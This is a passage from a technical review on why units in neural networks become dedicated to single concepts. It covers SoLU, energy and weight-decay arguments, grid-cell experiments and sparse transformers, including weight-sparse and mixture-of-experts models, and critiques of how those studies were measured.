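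The team then compared 300 units from SoLU models with 300 from ordinary ones. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each unit, reading texts that activated it strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They called a unit interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable units from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU fell about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU did not cause the whole gain.

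Some of the units had a clear function as well as a clear label. One unit in a one-layer model responded to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Its outgoing weights made the model more likely to predict more base64 and less likely to predict English words.

But Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU might hide other concepts. If it shrinks a pattern because the pattern is spread over many units, the normalisation step can enlarge it again, and later layers can use it. Anyone who inspected only the activations before normalisation could miss it. One of the researchers checked about a thousand responses of a unit for "left" and "right". After normalisation, a much larger share of its weak responses were to unrelated text, though the check was informal and not blinded.

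The researchers later trusted their measure less, because a unit that responds strongly to only one concept may respond weakly to many others. The same problem made one of AlexNet's units look like a butterfly detector. The experiment shows that an activation function can change what units respond to most strongly, but not that SoLU models have more dedicated units by a stricter test.

### Which units become selective

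In a simple enough network, it is possible to calculate how the activation function and the starting weights affect selectivity. Mastrogiuseppe, Hiratani and Latham (2023), in *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*, analysed a network with one layer of sigmoid units and a single output unit. In the basic task, it sorted 20 unrelated stimuli into two categories, A and B. They measured a unit's selectivity by comparing how much its responses differed between categories ($D_{\text{between}}$) and within them ($D_{\text{within}}$), using average squared differences:

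$$\frac{D_{\text{between}}-D_{\text{within}}}{D_{\text{between}}+D_{\text{within}}}.$$

Average selectivity rose in every network that learned the task, whatever its settings. It also rose in a harder task in which the context reversed the categories, but only a fraction of the units became strongly selective for category in that task.

In the basic task, the starting weights largely determined which units became the most selective. When backpropagation corrects a unit's incoming weights, the size of the correction is proportional to the unit's outgoing weight, so a unit with an outgoing weight of 0.01 gets a hundredth of the correction of an otherwise identical unit with a weight of 1. In a layer with many more units than there are stimuli, small changes to each weight are enough to learn the task, so the outgoing weights stay close to their random starting values throughout training. The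 units that start with strong connections to the output therefore become the most selective.

The activation function affected the pattern of responses across the layer. When the sigmoids had low thresholds and gentle slopes, units that came to respond more to A usually came to respond less to B, and about equal numbers of units preferred A and B. With high thresholds and steep slopes, a unit's responses to both categories tended to rise or fall together, and most units tended to prefer the same category. A researcher who counted such a network's units by their preferred category could therefore find many for A and few for B, even though the network had learned both. Recordings from monkeys show both patterns, the first in the prefrontal cortex and the second in the lateral intraparietal area.

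Like maximum informedness, this selectivity score can be perfect even when the gap between categories is tiny, so it can't identify dedicated units. The model does predict that the neurons that become most selective should be those that had the strongest connections to the relevant output area before learning. Neuroscientists can test this in the brain. Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues cite studies of the rodent prefrontal cortex in which neurons highly selective for the same variable all projected to the same area. This fits the prediction, but a proper test would require measuring the strength of those connections.

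## Energy costs and weight decay

A mixed code can avoid a ReLU's cut-off by adding a constant to each unit, so that no activation falls below zero. If the network is penalized for the energy its activity uses, the constant increases that penalty, because it makes each unit more active for every input. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) argues that the increase can be large enough to give each variable its own units. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) works out when this happens.

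The theory concerns a hidden layer with more units than variables. Activations can't be negative, just as a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes. Activity and connections both use energy, so the best code minimizes the average squared activation plus a multiple of the squared size of the weights. A weighted sum of the activations must recover every variable exactly, so the layer can't save energy by setting every activation to zero.

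### The price of mixing

In the simplest version, each activation is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant:

$$z = w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + b.$$

If the variables have a mean of zero, the unit's average squared activation is its variance plus $b^2$. The smallest constant that keeps the unit from going negative minimizes this average under that constraint, so $b = -\min(w_1s_1 + w_2s_2)$.

Suppose both weights are positive and each variable can fall as low as −1. A unit for $s_1$ alone needs a constant of $w_1$, and a unit for $s_2$ alone needs $w_2$. If both variables can be −1 at the same time, a unit that mixes them needs $w_1 + w_2$, and

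$$(w_1+w_2)^2 = w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2.$$

The last term is the extra energy that mixing uses. But if the variables never reach their lowest values at the same time, the mixed unit can have a smaller constant and may use less energy than two separate units.

We can compare the two cases in a small example. One code has one unit for $s_1$ and another for $s_2$. The other is the same code rotated by 45 degrees, with one unit for $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and one for $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$. The table gives each unit's variance plus its squared constant.

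| Inputs, all equally common | Each separate unit | Separate pair | Each mixed unit | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1), (−1,−1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 6 |
| (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1), (0,−1) | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 2 |

With the first set of inputs, each mixed unit would fall to $-\sqrt2$ without a constant, so separate units use less energy. With the second set, one variable is always zero when the other is at its lowest. The mixed units never fall below $-1/\sqrt2$, and they use less energy than separate units. The weights don't affect the comparison, because a rotation leaves their squared size unchanged.

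### Range and independence

Whittington and colleagues proved their result for independent variables. If two variables are independent, every combination of their values can occur, including both being at their lowest. Dorrell and colleagues showed that the result depends on whether this combination of extremes can occur, which is also possible when the variables are not independent.

Correlation alone doesn't make mixing more energy-efficient. Suppose (1,1) and (−1,−1) each make up 45% of the inputs, and (1,−1) and (−1,1) each make up 5%. The variables have a correlation of 0.8, but the separate pair still uses 4 units of energy and the mixed pair still uses 6, because the constants depend only on the lowest values and a rotation doesn't change the total variance. In the second row of the table, the variables are uncorrelated, yet mixing uses less energy.

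For two variables, the exact condition for separate units is

$$\left(\min[w_1s_1+w_2s_2]\right)^2 + 2w_1w_2\langle s_1s_2\rangle > (w_1\min s_1)^2 + (w_2\min s_2)^2$$

for all nonzero weights, positive or negative. The angle brackets mean an average over the data. Each variable has a mean of zero and a sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. If the condition fails for even one pair of weights, the best code has at least some mixed units. The condition doesn't depend on how much weights cost relative to activity.

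This test has a geometric version when the variables are uncorrelated and their lowest values are both −1. Separate units are best if a rubber band stretched around all the data points would enclose a circle of radius 1 around the mean. The four corners of a square pass this test, but the four points in the second row fail because they form a diamond whose sides cut through the circle.

A single data point can therefore change whether separate units are best. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 points, with one at each corner of the square and the other 996 spread evenly over the diamond inside it. Separate units are best because all four corners occur. If we delete the point at (−1,−1), the lowest value of $s_1+s_2$ rises from −2 to about −1. A unit for the sum then needs a squared constant of about 1, while separate units with the same weights need squared constants that add up to 2, so the best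 code includes some units that respond to both variables.

Dorrell and colleagues confirmed that this happens by finding the best codes for two data sets that differed by one point. They also generated many other data sets. Their condition predicted which ones would lead to mixed units, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

### Two weaknesses of the proof

This extreme sensitivity comes from requiring the layer to recover every input perfectly. Dorrell and colleagues tried a data set with four corners, one of which made up only 1% of the data. The best code had separate units when errors were penalized heavily, but with a lighter penalty it reproduced the rare corner badly and mixed the variables. In practice, the range that matters is probably the range of inputs common enough to be worth reproducing accurately.

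The assumption that activations are weighted sums of the variables is a more serious weakness. The original version of one of Whittington and colleagues' theorems left this assumption out, and their corrected version includes a counterexample with two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1. The network uses two units for the variables' sum, one active when the sum is positive and the other when it is negative, instead of adding a constant. It does the same for their difference. Each of the four units mixes both variables, yet together they use half as much activity as the best linear code with output weights of the same size.

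Splitting each original variable into a positive and a negative unit would use exactly as much activity as splitting the sum and the difference. So in this example, the activity cost does not favor dedicated units once a network can use the ReLU in this way. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) found that splitting a variable between two units is efficient when the variable is usually active but not when it is usually near zero. The counterexample may therefore matter less for rare concepts.

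Rare concepts that are either on or off strengthen the linear argument for separate units. If two independent concepts are each present with probability $p$, separate units use an average energy of $2p$, while the 45-degree mixture uses $2p + 0.5$. At $p = 0.01$, these energies are 0.02 and 0.52. Rarity encouraged concepts to share dimensions in the toy model of feature superposition, but that network had too few dimensions and its activity was not penalized. The layer considered here has enough units, and its activity is penalized.

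### Tests in trained networks

Both teams also trained nonlinear networks, because the linear theory can't establish what those learn. Whittington and colleagues trained a network to turn one mixture of six independent variables into another. They scored each unit by the share of its information that concerned the variable it encoded most strongly, so two units encoding the same variable didn't lower the score. With nonnegative activations and penalties on both activity and weights, the hidden units separated the six variables. When they removed any one of these three constraints, the units stayed mixed. The same constraints also separated variables in autoencoders, including deep nonlinear ones.

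Dorrell and colleagues tested the more specific prediction about corners. In one task, a network with 25 hidden ReLU units saw a 9 × 9 image with a single bright pixel. It had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and where it was within that region, each as a number from one to nine. When all 81 combinations were equally common, different units encoded the two numbers. The researchers then changed the training data in three ways:

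- Removing combinations from one corner of the range, where both numbers are extreme, made the units increasingly mixed.
- Removing combinations along the diagonals, starting from the middle, had much less effect, even though it also made the numbers dependent on each other.
- Repeating some combinations, so that the numbers became correlated, also had much less effect.

This is good evidence that the range of the data matters in nonlinear networks too, because the researchers compared changes that created similar amounts of statistical dependence. The same pattern appeared in an autoencoder with three variables and in another that compressed realistic images. In the pixel task, removing a single corner combination did not produce mixed units, which fits the linear condition. The two numbers run from −4 to 4 around their mean, so removing (−4,−4) raises their lowest sum only from −8 to about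 −7. A unit for the sum would still need a squared constant of about 49, while two separate units need about 32 in total.

Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to produce two waves, $\cos(\omega_1t)$ and $\cos(\omega_2t)$. If the second frequency is twice the first, the second wave is at its highest whenever the first is at its lowest, so the waves never reach −1 together and mixing them in the same units saves energy. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come as close as you like to every combination of values, and separate units are better. The trained networks followed this pattern, as did nonlinear ones on a related task. Ratios such as 3:2 also led to separate units, although the researchers proved this only for some cases.

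In another experiment, a network with 64 recurrent ReLU units learned to imitate a two-unit network whose activity the researchers controlled. The separation remained when they correlated the two activations but kept the corners. It disappeared when they removed the corners, and weakened more slowly when they made the corners rarer.

These recurrent networks tracked several variables at once, as in the memory experiments. Networks that had to produce two waves could end up with either code, depending on which combinations occurred, so the number of variables did not determine the code.

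### Grid cells and reward

The theory also offers an explanation for two conflicting experiments on grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that each fire at many regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. The conflict is over whether these cells encode only the animal's position or also something else, such as where the rewards are.

In 2019, William Butler and colleagues reported that rewards could rotate the pattern of grid cells but that the cells still encoded only position. Charlotte Boccara and colleagues reported that year that the cells' firing locations shifted towards rewards, so that the cells encoded a mix of position and reward.

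Whittington and colleagues attributed the difference to whether the variables were independent. They trained a model to predict its location, whether an object was there, and the best direction to move. When objects appeared in different places in different environments, the model developed grid-like units that ignored the objects and other units that responded to position relative to the objects. When the objects were always in the same places, the grid-like units shifted towards them. Without a ReLU, the model had only one group of units, with no clear specialisation.

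Dorrell and colleagues pointed out that position and reward weren't independent in Butler's experiment either, because rewards were much more likely in some places. But the animals alternated between sessions with a fixed reward location and sessions with randomly placed food, so every combination of position and reward could occur. Boccara's team kept the possible reward locations fixed all day, which made some combinations impossible.

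To test this explanation, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to report both their position in a room and their displacement from a reward. The rewards were scattered at random in some rooms and were at one of two fixed locations in the rest. As the researchers increased the share of rooms with fixed rewards, the networks kept separate units for position and reward, and the units became mixed only when every room had fixed rewards.

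The account fits both experiments, but the researchers already knew the results they were trying to explain. The experiments also differed in other ways. Boccara's animals, for example, repeatedly ran the same paths between rewards. A stronger test would repeat Boccara's experiment with some random-reward sessions added. If the theory is right, the grid cells should go back to encoding only position, provided these sessions are common enough.

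If the theory is right, some mixed cells elsewhere in the brain may save energy rather than support the flexible classification proposed for the prefrontal cortex. Others may only look mixed. In one simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find that the units for the third seemed to respond to a mixture of those two.

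### What weight decay does

The theory includes penalties on both activity and weights, but most artificial networks are trained with weight decay alone. Whittington and colleagues note that activity penalties are less common in machine learning. It therefore matters which of the two penalties produces dedicated units.

The activity cost leads a network to give independent variables their own units. Dorrell and colleagues proved that if the strength with which a layer encodes each variable is fixed, the weight cost is lowest whenever the variables lie along directions at right angles. Separate units meet this condition, but so does any rotation of them, so the weight cost alone does not favor separate units.

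Weight decay doesn't itself favour any unit's axis, but it stops a network from lowering the activity penalty just by rescaling. Without it, a network could divide all its hidden activations by 10 and multiply its output weights by 10, which would reduce the activity penalty by a factor of 100 and leave its answers unchanged. This explains why Whittington and colleagues' networks stayed mixed without a weight penalty.

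Categories are different because only one is present at a time. Suppose a layer represents two categories by the patterns (1,0) and (0,1), and each category has its own output unit. The squared output weights add up to 2. If the patterns are instead (0.8,0.6) and (0.6,0.8), the activity cost is the same, but the patterns are more similar, so telling them apart requires larger output weights, whose squares add up to about 25.5. The weights are smallest when the patterns are at right angles, and patterns without negative values can be at right angles only if they share no active units. For categories, then, the combination of weight decay, the activity cost and the ban on negative activations favours dedicated units.

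Whittington and colleagues proved a general version of this result and suggested that it might explain neurons that respond to one person, such as the Jennifer Aniston cell. The argument requires at least one unit for every category that the rest of the network must read out, so it doesn't apply when there are fewer units than categories. The type of activity penalty also matters. Whittington and colleagues found that a penalty on absolute activations, which encourages sparse activity, produced dedicated units for categories but not for independent variables.

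Weight decay has another effect in ReLU networks when it applies to the layers on both sides of a unit. Suppose a unit has an incoming weight $a$ and an outgoing weight $b$. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ doesn't change what the unit contributes to the output, which depends on the product $c = ab$. Since $(|a|-|b|)^2$ can't be negative,

$$a^2 + b^2 \ge 2|c|,$$

and the two sides are equal when the weights are the same size. Training with weight decay therefore amounts to penalising the absolute size of each unit's contribution. Penalties of this kind tend to remove small contributions completely, which favours solutions with fewer different units. They don't discourage exact copies, because two units that each contribute $c/2$ cost as much together as one that contributes $c$.

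A network can use fewer units without giving each concept its own. Suppose two concepts, A and B, are never negative, and the output must equal A + B. With a dedicated unit for each concept, the sum of squared weights is at least 2 per unit, or 4 in total. One unit that adds the concepts can produce the same output with a sum of $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83, so weight decay favours the mixed unit. If the network must output A and B separately, dedicated units and a rotated pair, in which each unit mixes A and B, both have a minimum sum of 4, as long as weight decay doesn't apply to the biases.

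Dorrell and colleagues (2026) show that when the variables reach the network in overlapping patterns, weight decay also encourages the hidden layer to encode them in overlapping directions. This can make units mix variables they would otherwise separate, though in some cases it does the reverse. The effect of weight decay on selectivity therefore depends on the data.

### Experiments that vary weight decay

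Few experiments have varied weight decay and measured the selectivity of single units. The closest is a test by Whittington and colleagues on variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few noisy numbers and then reconstruct it. The standard loss for these networks already penalizes activity. The researchers constrained the ten units holding the compressed image to be nonnegative and varied the penalty on some of the decoder's weights from 0.01 to 1. A stronger penalty led to higher selectivity scores on two sets of artificial images, one generated from six variables and the other from five.

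The score they used, the mutual information gap, compares the most informative unit for a variable with the second most informative. A network can raise this score by dropping duplicate units, even if the remaining unit is no more selective than before. When the researchers changed one unit at a time, the reconstructed image mostly changed in one respect, which suggests that the units were selective. But the experiment always included an activity cost, so it can't show that weight decay alone would have the same effect. The pixel experiment by Dorrell and colleagues has a similar limitation, since a single setting controlled the penalties on both weights and activity.

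Liu and colleagues varied weight decay over a wider range, from −1 to 1, in their version of the toy model, which had 1,000 concepts and between 10 and 100 dimensions. Negative values pushed the length of each concept's vector towards 1 instead of shrinking it. With low or negative decay, the network stored nearly all the concepts in overlapping directions, but with strong decay it stored only about as many concepts as it had dimensions, mostly the common concepts. This held for a variety of concept frequencies.

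The likely reason is that storing a concept requires weights of about the same size whether it is common or rare, but storing a rare one reduces the error less. Strong weight decay therefore reduces feature superposition mainly by making the network drop rare concepts. Liu and colleagues measured directions rather than units, and their hidden layer had no activation function to align those directions with units. Their experiment shows that weight decay can affect whether concepts share dimensions, but it doesn't test whether weight decay gives a concept its own unit.

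Slower decay helped Jermyn and colleagues find networks with more dedicated units, but that decay applied only to the biases, so the result is little evidence about ordinary weight decay.

To separate the effect of weight decay from that of an activity penalty, researchers could train the same ReLU network at several levels of weight decay, with and without the penalty, and measure every unit with a test whose score doesn't rise when the network drops duplicate units. They would also need to vary whether the concepts occur independently or one at a time, because the theory predicts that weight decay will matter more for categories, which occur one at a time.

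## Enforced sparsity in transformers

Penalties on activity and weights discourage some codes, but a network can still mix concepts if the benefit outweighs the penalty. A designer can instead impose a hard limit. Researchers have studied three such limits in transformers: limits on the number of units active at once, the number of nonzero connections, and, in mixture-of-experts models, the number of sub-networks that process each token.

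### Few active units

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer had 8,192 ReLU units. For each token, the layer kept the eight highest activations and set the rest to zero.

This limit reduces the number of concepts a layer can represent at once if each is spread over several units. With a limit of eight active units per token, the layer can represent eight concepts that use one unit each, but only two if each concept needs three units of its own. The limit also removes weak responses. When a unit responds slightly to an unrelated concept, other units usually respond more strongly, so its activation becomes exactly zero. Later layers then can't use the weak response, whereas in models with SoLU they could.

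Korznikov and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen units by automated interpretation, testing each unit's description on ten new texts that activated the unit and ten that did not.

| Model | Units per layer | Limit on active units | Score (chance 0.5) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
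| Same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The comparison at equal width is the most useful because those two models differ only in the limit. More units may help a little, but the limit has a much larger effect. This is among the clearest results on any proposed cause, since the researchers changed only the limit in a network trained on real text and scored a random sample of units.

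However, the test can't show whether a unit responds every time its concept is present. Suppose loud noises make up 0.1% of the text, and a unit for loud noises misses half of them. Ten random examples where the unit is inactive would include a missed noise only about 0.5% of the time, so the score would hardly change. The limit of eight active units makes such misses more likely, because a unit is inactive whenever eight others respond more strongly.

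The researchers also looked at 20 random units by hand and found a recognisable concept for each, such as loud sounds, planning verbs or the moral at the end of a story. Some concepts combined a word with its context. For example, one unit responded to "from" in phrases like "tired from playing". One would expect this if a tight limit on activity encourages units for things that occur together.

Weak responses were sometimes less specific than strong ones. One unit responded most strongly to the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, but it also responded, at about a tenth of its peak activation, to "that" in a sentence about a tired prince. The limit removes most stray responses, but evidently not all.

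To test whether the units mattered, Korznikov and colleagues took 16 prompts and looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce each prediction with all the others set to zero. For 15 of the prompts, 50 units or fewer gave the correct word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median set had 12 units. For a prompt about a hungry boy, 11 units were enough to predict "eat", and removing them cut the word's probability to a fifth. Removing 11 random units had almost no effect.

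A set of units can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, though. Three units were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but with them removed, the word kept 91% of its original probability. As with the sentiment neuron, other units carried the same information.

### Compressing a sparse layer

Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to observe units becoming polysemantic. They trained a layer of 1,024 units, with no limit on activity, to produce the same output as the model's 8,192-unit middle layer when given the same input. The smaller layer did this fairly accurately, with a normalised error of 0.078.

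They then measured the average activity of each unit in the small layer when a given sparse unit was active. About 20 units of the small layer accounted for 80% of this activity, and each unit of the small layer drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse units. The second number adds little to the first, because if each of 8,192 sparse units maps to 20 units in a layer an eighth of the size, each unit in that layer must map to about 160 sparse units on average.

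One unit of the small layer combined four sparse units that responded to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", each in its own kind of phrase. On average, though, sparse units that were often active together mapped to more similar sets of units in the small layer than those rarely active together. This agrees with the finding that networks place correlated concepts close together when they have too few dimensions. The small layer's weights also resembled averages of the weights of the sparse units it replaced, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the units.

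The experiment shows how one layer can mix concepts that another keeps apart, but it doesn't prove that compression was the cause. The small layer had fewer units than the sparse one, but it also had no limit on activity. The wide language model without a limit scored only 0.667, so a layer with 8,192 unrestricted units might also have mixed the concepts. Training such a layer on the same task would separate the two possible causes.

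Because the sparse units are known, researchers can also use the model to test methods for finding concept directions in ordinary networks. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer's output, with the right number of units and the right limit on activity. On average, a true unit's output direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the closest direction the autoencoder found. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without recovering the units that produced them.

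### Few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited connections instead. They trained transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until the sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

Unlike weight decay, a limit on the number of weights favours particular axes. In the earlier example of two concepts, giving each its own unit takes two incoming weights of size 1, if the previous layer also keeps the concepts separate. The rotated code takes four, two of size 0.8 and two of size 0.6. The squared weights add up to 2 in both cases, so weight decay penalises both codes equally, but the rotated one uses twice as many connections. With 1,000 concepts, dedicated units could need as few as 1,000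 incoming weights, while a code that mixed all the concepts in every unit would need a million.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of components that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. The components were MLP units, attention channels, and the places where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. At equal loss on ordinary code, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model.

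Part of this difference comes from counting connections. Ten units that read from the same ten coordinates have 100 connections in a dense model, but ten units in a sparse model might have only 20, whether or not any of them is dedicated to one concept. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* makes the related point that weight sparsity automatically leads to sparse circuits if one treats the model's own units and coordinates as the concepts. Evidence for dedicated units therefore has to come from what the components respond to.

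That evidence is encouraging but limited, because Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. In the circuit for closing strings, one value is positive after either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. An attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to choose the closing one. The circuit has 12 components and nine connections.

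Gao and colleagues checked these components on ordinary code and found that only some stood for exactly one concept. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several components that also did other things, though much less so than in dense models. They suggest that sharing concepts within small groups of components may be useful to the network, or that much wider models might stop doing it.

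A component can also represent one concept with a range of values, not just on or off. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, the size of one coordinate represents the nesting depth. The circuit calculates this depth by averaging over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

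#### Separating weight sparsity from activation sparsity

The weight-sparse models also limited activity, allowing only a quarter of the values at each location in the network to be nonzero. This limit could have produced some of these results, though it is mild compared with Korznikov and colleagues' limit of eight active units in 8,192.

Gao and colleagues varied the limits on nonzero weights and on activity separately. Allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller even when the limit on activity stayed the same, so weight sparsity has an effect of its own. Some activation sparsity helped further, but too much worsened the trade-off between loss and circuit size. They also report that weight sparsity lets a model keep more units active without making them polysemantic.

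Weight sparsity in turn made activity sparser. The kurtosis of the residual stream increased as the researchers removed more weights. Adam can also raise kurtosis, but it probably doesn't explain the increase because all the models used a version of it. The two kinds of sparsity therefore have overlapping effects, but neither is just a by-product of the other.

#### Whether the circuits are faithful

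A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the intact model uses. The search looks for any set of components that performs the task when the others are frozen, so it could find one that the model rarely relies on. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the model's real computations. Gao and colleagues had shown that removing a circuit from the full model badly damages the task, so its components do matter. But the components may not work together in the way the circuit diagram shows, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail stricter tests.

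Compact circuits may not require sparse training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits traced through the MLP units of ordinary language models are as sparse as those traced through the features of sparse autoencoders. A few units can explain a prediction even if each also has other roles, so this finding doesn't show that the units are dedicated to single concepts. It does make small circuits a weaker argument for weight sparsity.

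### What single weights do

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined when each weight matters, so they didn't have to choose tasks. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at which tokens the weight affected. One weight, for example, mattered at the words "import" and "from".

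A description is good if restoring the weight only where the program applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%. The program must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, which rules out trivially broad descriptions. The researchers retested the best program for each weight on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
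|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. Some of the gap arises because a single weight in a dense model usually has very little effect, which makes it hard to describe. But the sparse models also did better when the weights being compared had effects of similar size.

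Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim consider their figures a lower bound, because the programs could refer only to the tokens themselves and not, for example, to whether a phrase described a person. The test also covers individual weights rather than whole units, so a unit whose weights each have a clear description could still combine unrelated things.

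Case studies of two sparse transformers show how a unit's selectivity can come from its connections. One unit in Gao and colleagues' model responded mainly to numbers. Of its nine nonzero incoming weights, some mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones. A unit in Drori's model had some weights that activated it for verbs of speech and others that suppressed it for verbs of thinking. A unit dedicated to one concept can therefore have separate weights for different parts of that concept, or weights that keep it from responding to something similar.

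### Few experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router activates only some of the sub-networks, or experts, for each input. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less feature superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* by adding a router and several experts to a toy model.

Chaudhari and colleagues compared a dense model that had 20 dimensions for 100 concepts with models that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Feature superposition was greatest in the dense model and fell as the number of experts rose. They attribute this to the router. Two concepts interfere only if the router sends them to the same expert, so each concept can interfere with fewer others.

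The models with experts also stored fewer concepts per dimension, often only about one. Their loss was higher than the dense model's no matter how rare the concepts were, although the gap narrowed with more experts. In principle, a model could avoid both overlap and error with one expert for every set of concepts that can occur together. With 100 concepts and at most five present at a time, that would take about 75 million experts.

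The router's initialization also influenced which concepts an expert stored without overlap. An expert that began with its own group of concepts usually gave the most important ones their own directions. But Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that concepts overlap little, not that each has its own unit.

Herbst and colleagues tested units directly for 58 concepts in six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones. The concepts included parts of speech, features of computer code and whether text is part of a formula. For each concept, they trained probes on one to 64 units. One-unit probes often did nearly as well as larger ones in the mixture-of-experts models but did clearly worse in the dense models. The advantage over dense models was greatest in the mixture-of-experts models that used the smallest share of their experts for each token.

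Total size doesn't seem to explain this. OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token, did better than a dense seven-billion-parameter model from the same family. However, the way Herbst and colleagues chose and scored the probes could explain much of the difference.

### Why the expert scores may be too high

Herbst and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of each dense model and on every expert of each mixture-of-experts model, then reported the best probe for each concept. For a mixture-of-experts model, the number of candidate probes per concept is the number of layers times the number of experts per layer, or slightly fewer if some layers have no experts.

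| Model | Share of experts used per token | Candidate probes per concept |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 |
| Qwen3-4B | dense | 36 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 768 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 9% | 1,848 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 6% | 3,055 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 6,144 |

The models with the sparsest routing also had the most chances to find a good probe. If any score was high by chance, choosing the best one would favor it.

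Luck affects the scores of expert probes more because each expert sees fewer tokens. The researchers collected 5,000 tokens per concept, kept the ones the router sent to each expert, and tested on a quarter of those. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an average expert would get about 312 tokens, 78 of them for testing. If every probe had a true accuracy of 80% and the probes were independent, the best of 6,144 expert probes would score about 95% by chance. The best of 36 dense probes, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 82%. Real probes are neither independent nor equally good, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but it shows that picking the best probe could by itself produce a large gap.

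The router's filtering may matter even more. Half of the original tokens contained the concept, but Herbst and colleagues don't mention restoring this balance after filtering. If the router sends an expert 30% of the tokens that contain a concept and 3% of those that don't, 91% of the tokens that arrive will contain the concept. A probe that ignored the unit and always predicted the concept would then have an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced tokens. Choosing the best-scoring expert would therefore tend to favor experts whose tokens the router had already sorted by concept.

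Filtering also hides misses. In this example, 70% of the concept's tokens never reach the expert, so its units can't respond to them. Even a unit that identified the concept perfectly among the tokens its expert receives would have an F1 of at most 0.46 on all 5,000 tokens. This needn't count against a localist code, since other experts could have their own units for the same concept, but anyone who monitored only that one unit would miss most occurrences.

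Herbst and colleagues filtered because they wanted to know what a unit represents when the model uses it. Their results show that the router and the unit together often identify a concept well, but not how much the unit contributes. The trend with sparser routing could come partly or entirely from the filtering. Nobody seems to have published an independent check.

A fairer comparison would use one set of tokens to choose the best expert and another to score it, with the same balance of concepts for every probe. It would also divide each dense layer into random groups of units the size of an expert, so that both kinds of model had a similar number of candidates. If one-unit probes still did better in the mixture-of-experts models, there would be much stronger evidence that sparse routing causes dedicated units.

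The evidence on the other side is weak too. Korznikov and colleagues write that the active units of mixture-of-experts models remain polysemantic, and cite *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025). That paper studies whole experts, and argues that a common training objective, which spreads tokens evenly among experts, makes them too similar. Guo and colleagues added objectives that pushed experts' outputs apart and made routing more decisive, which reduced the overlap between experts by up to 45% and improved performance. This shows that sparse routing doesn't guarantee specialised experts, but it doesn't show whether single units are dedicated to single concepts.

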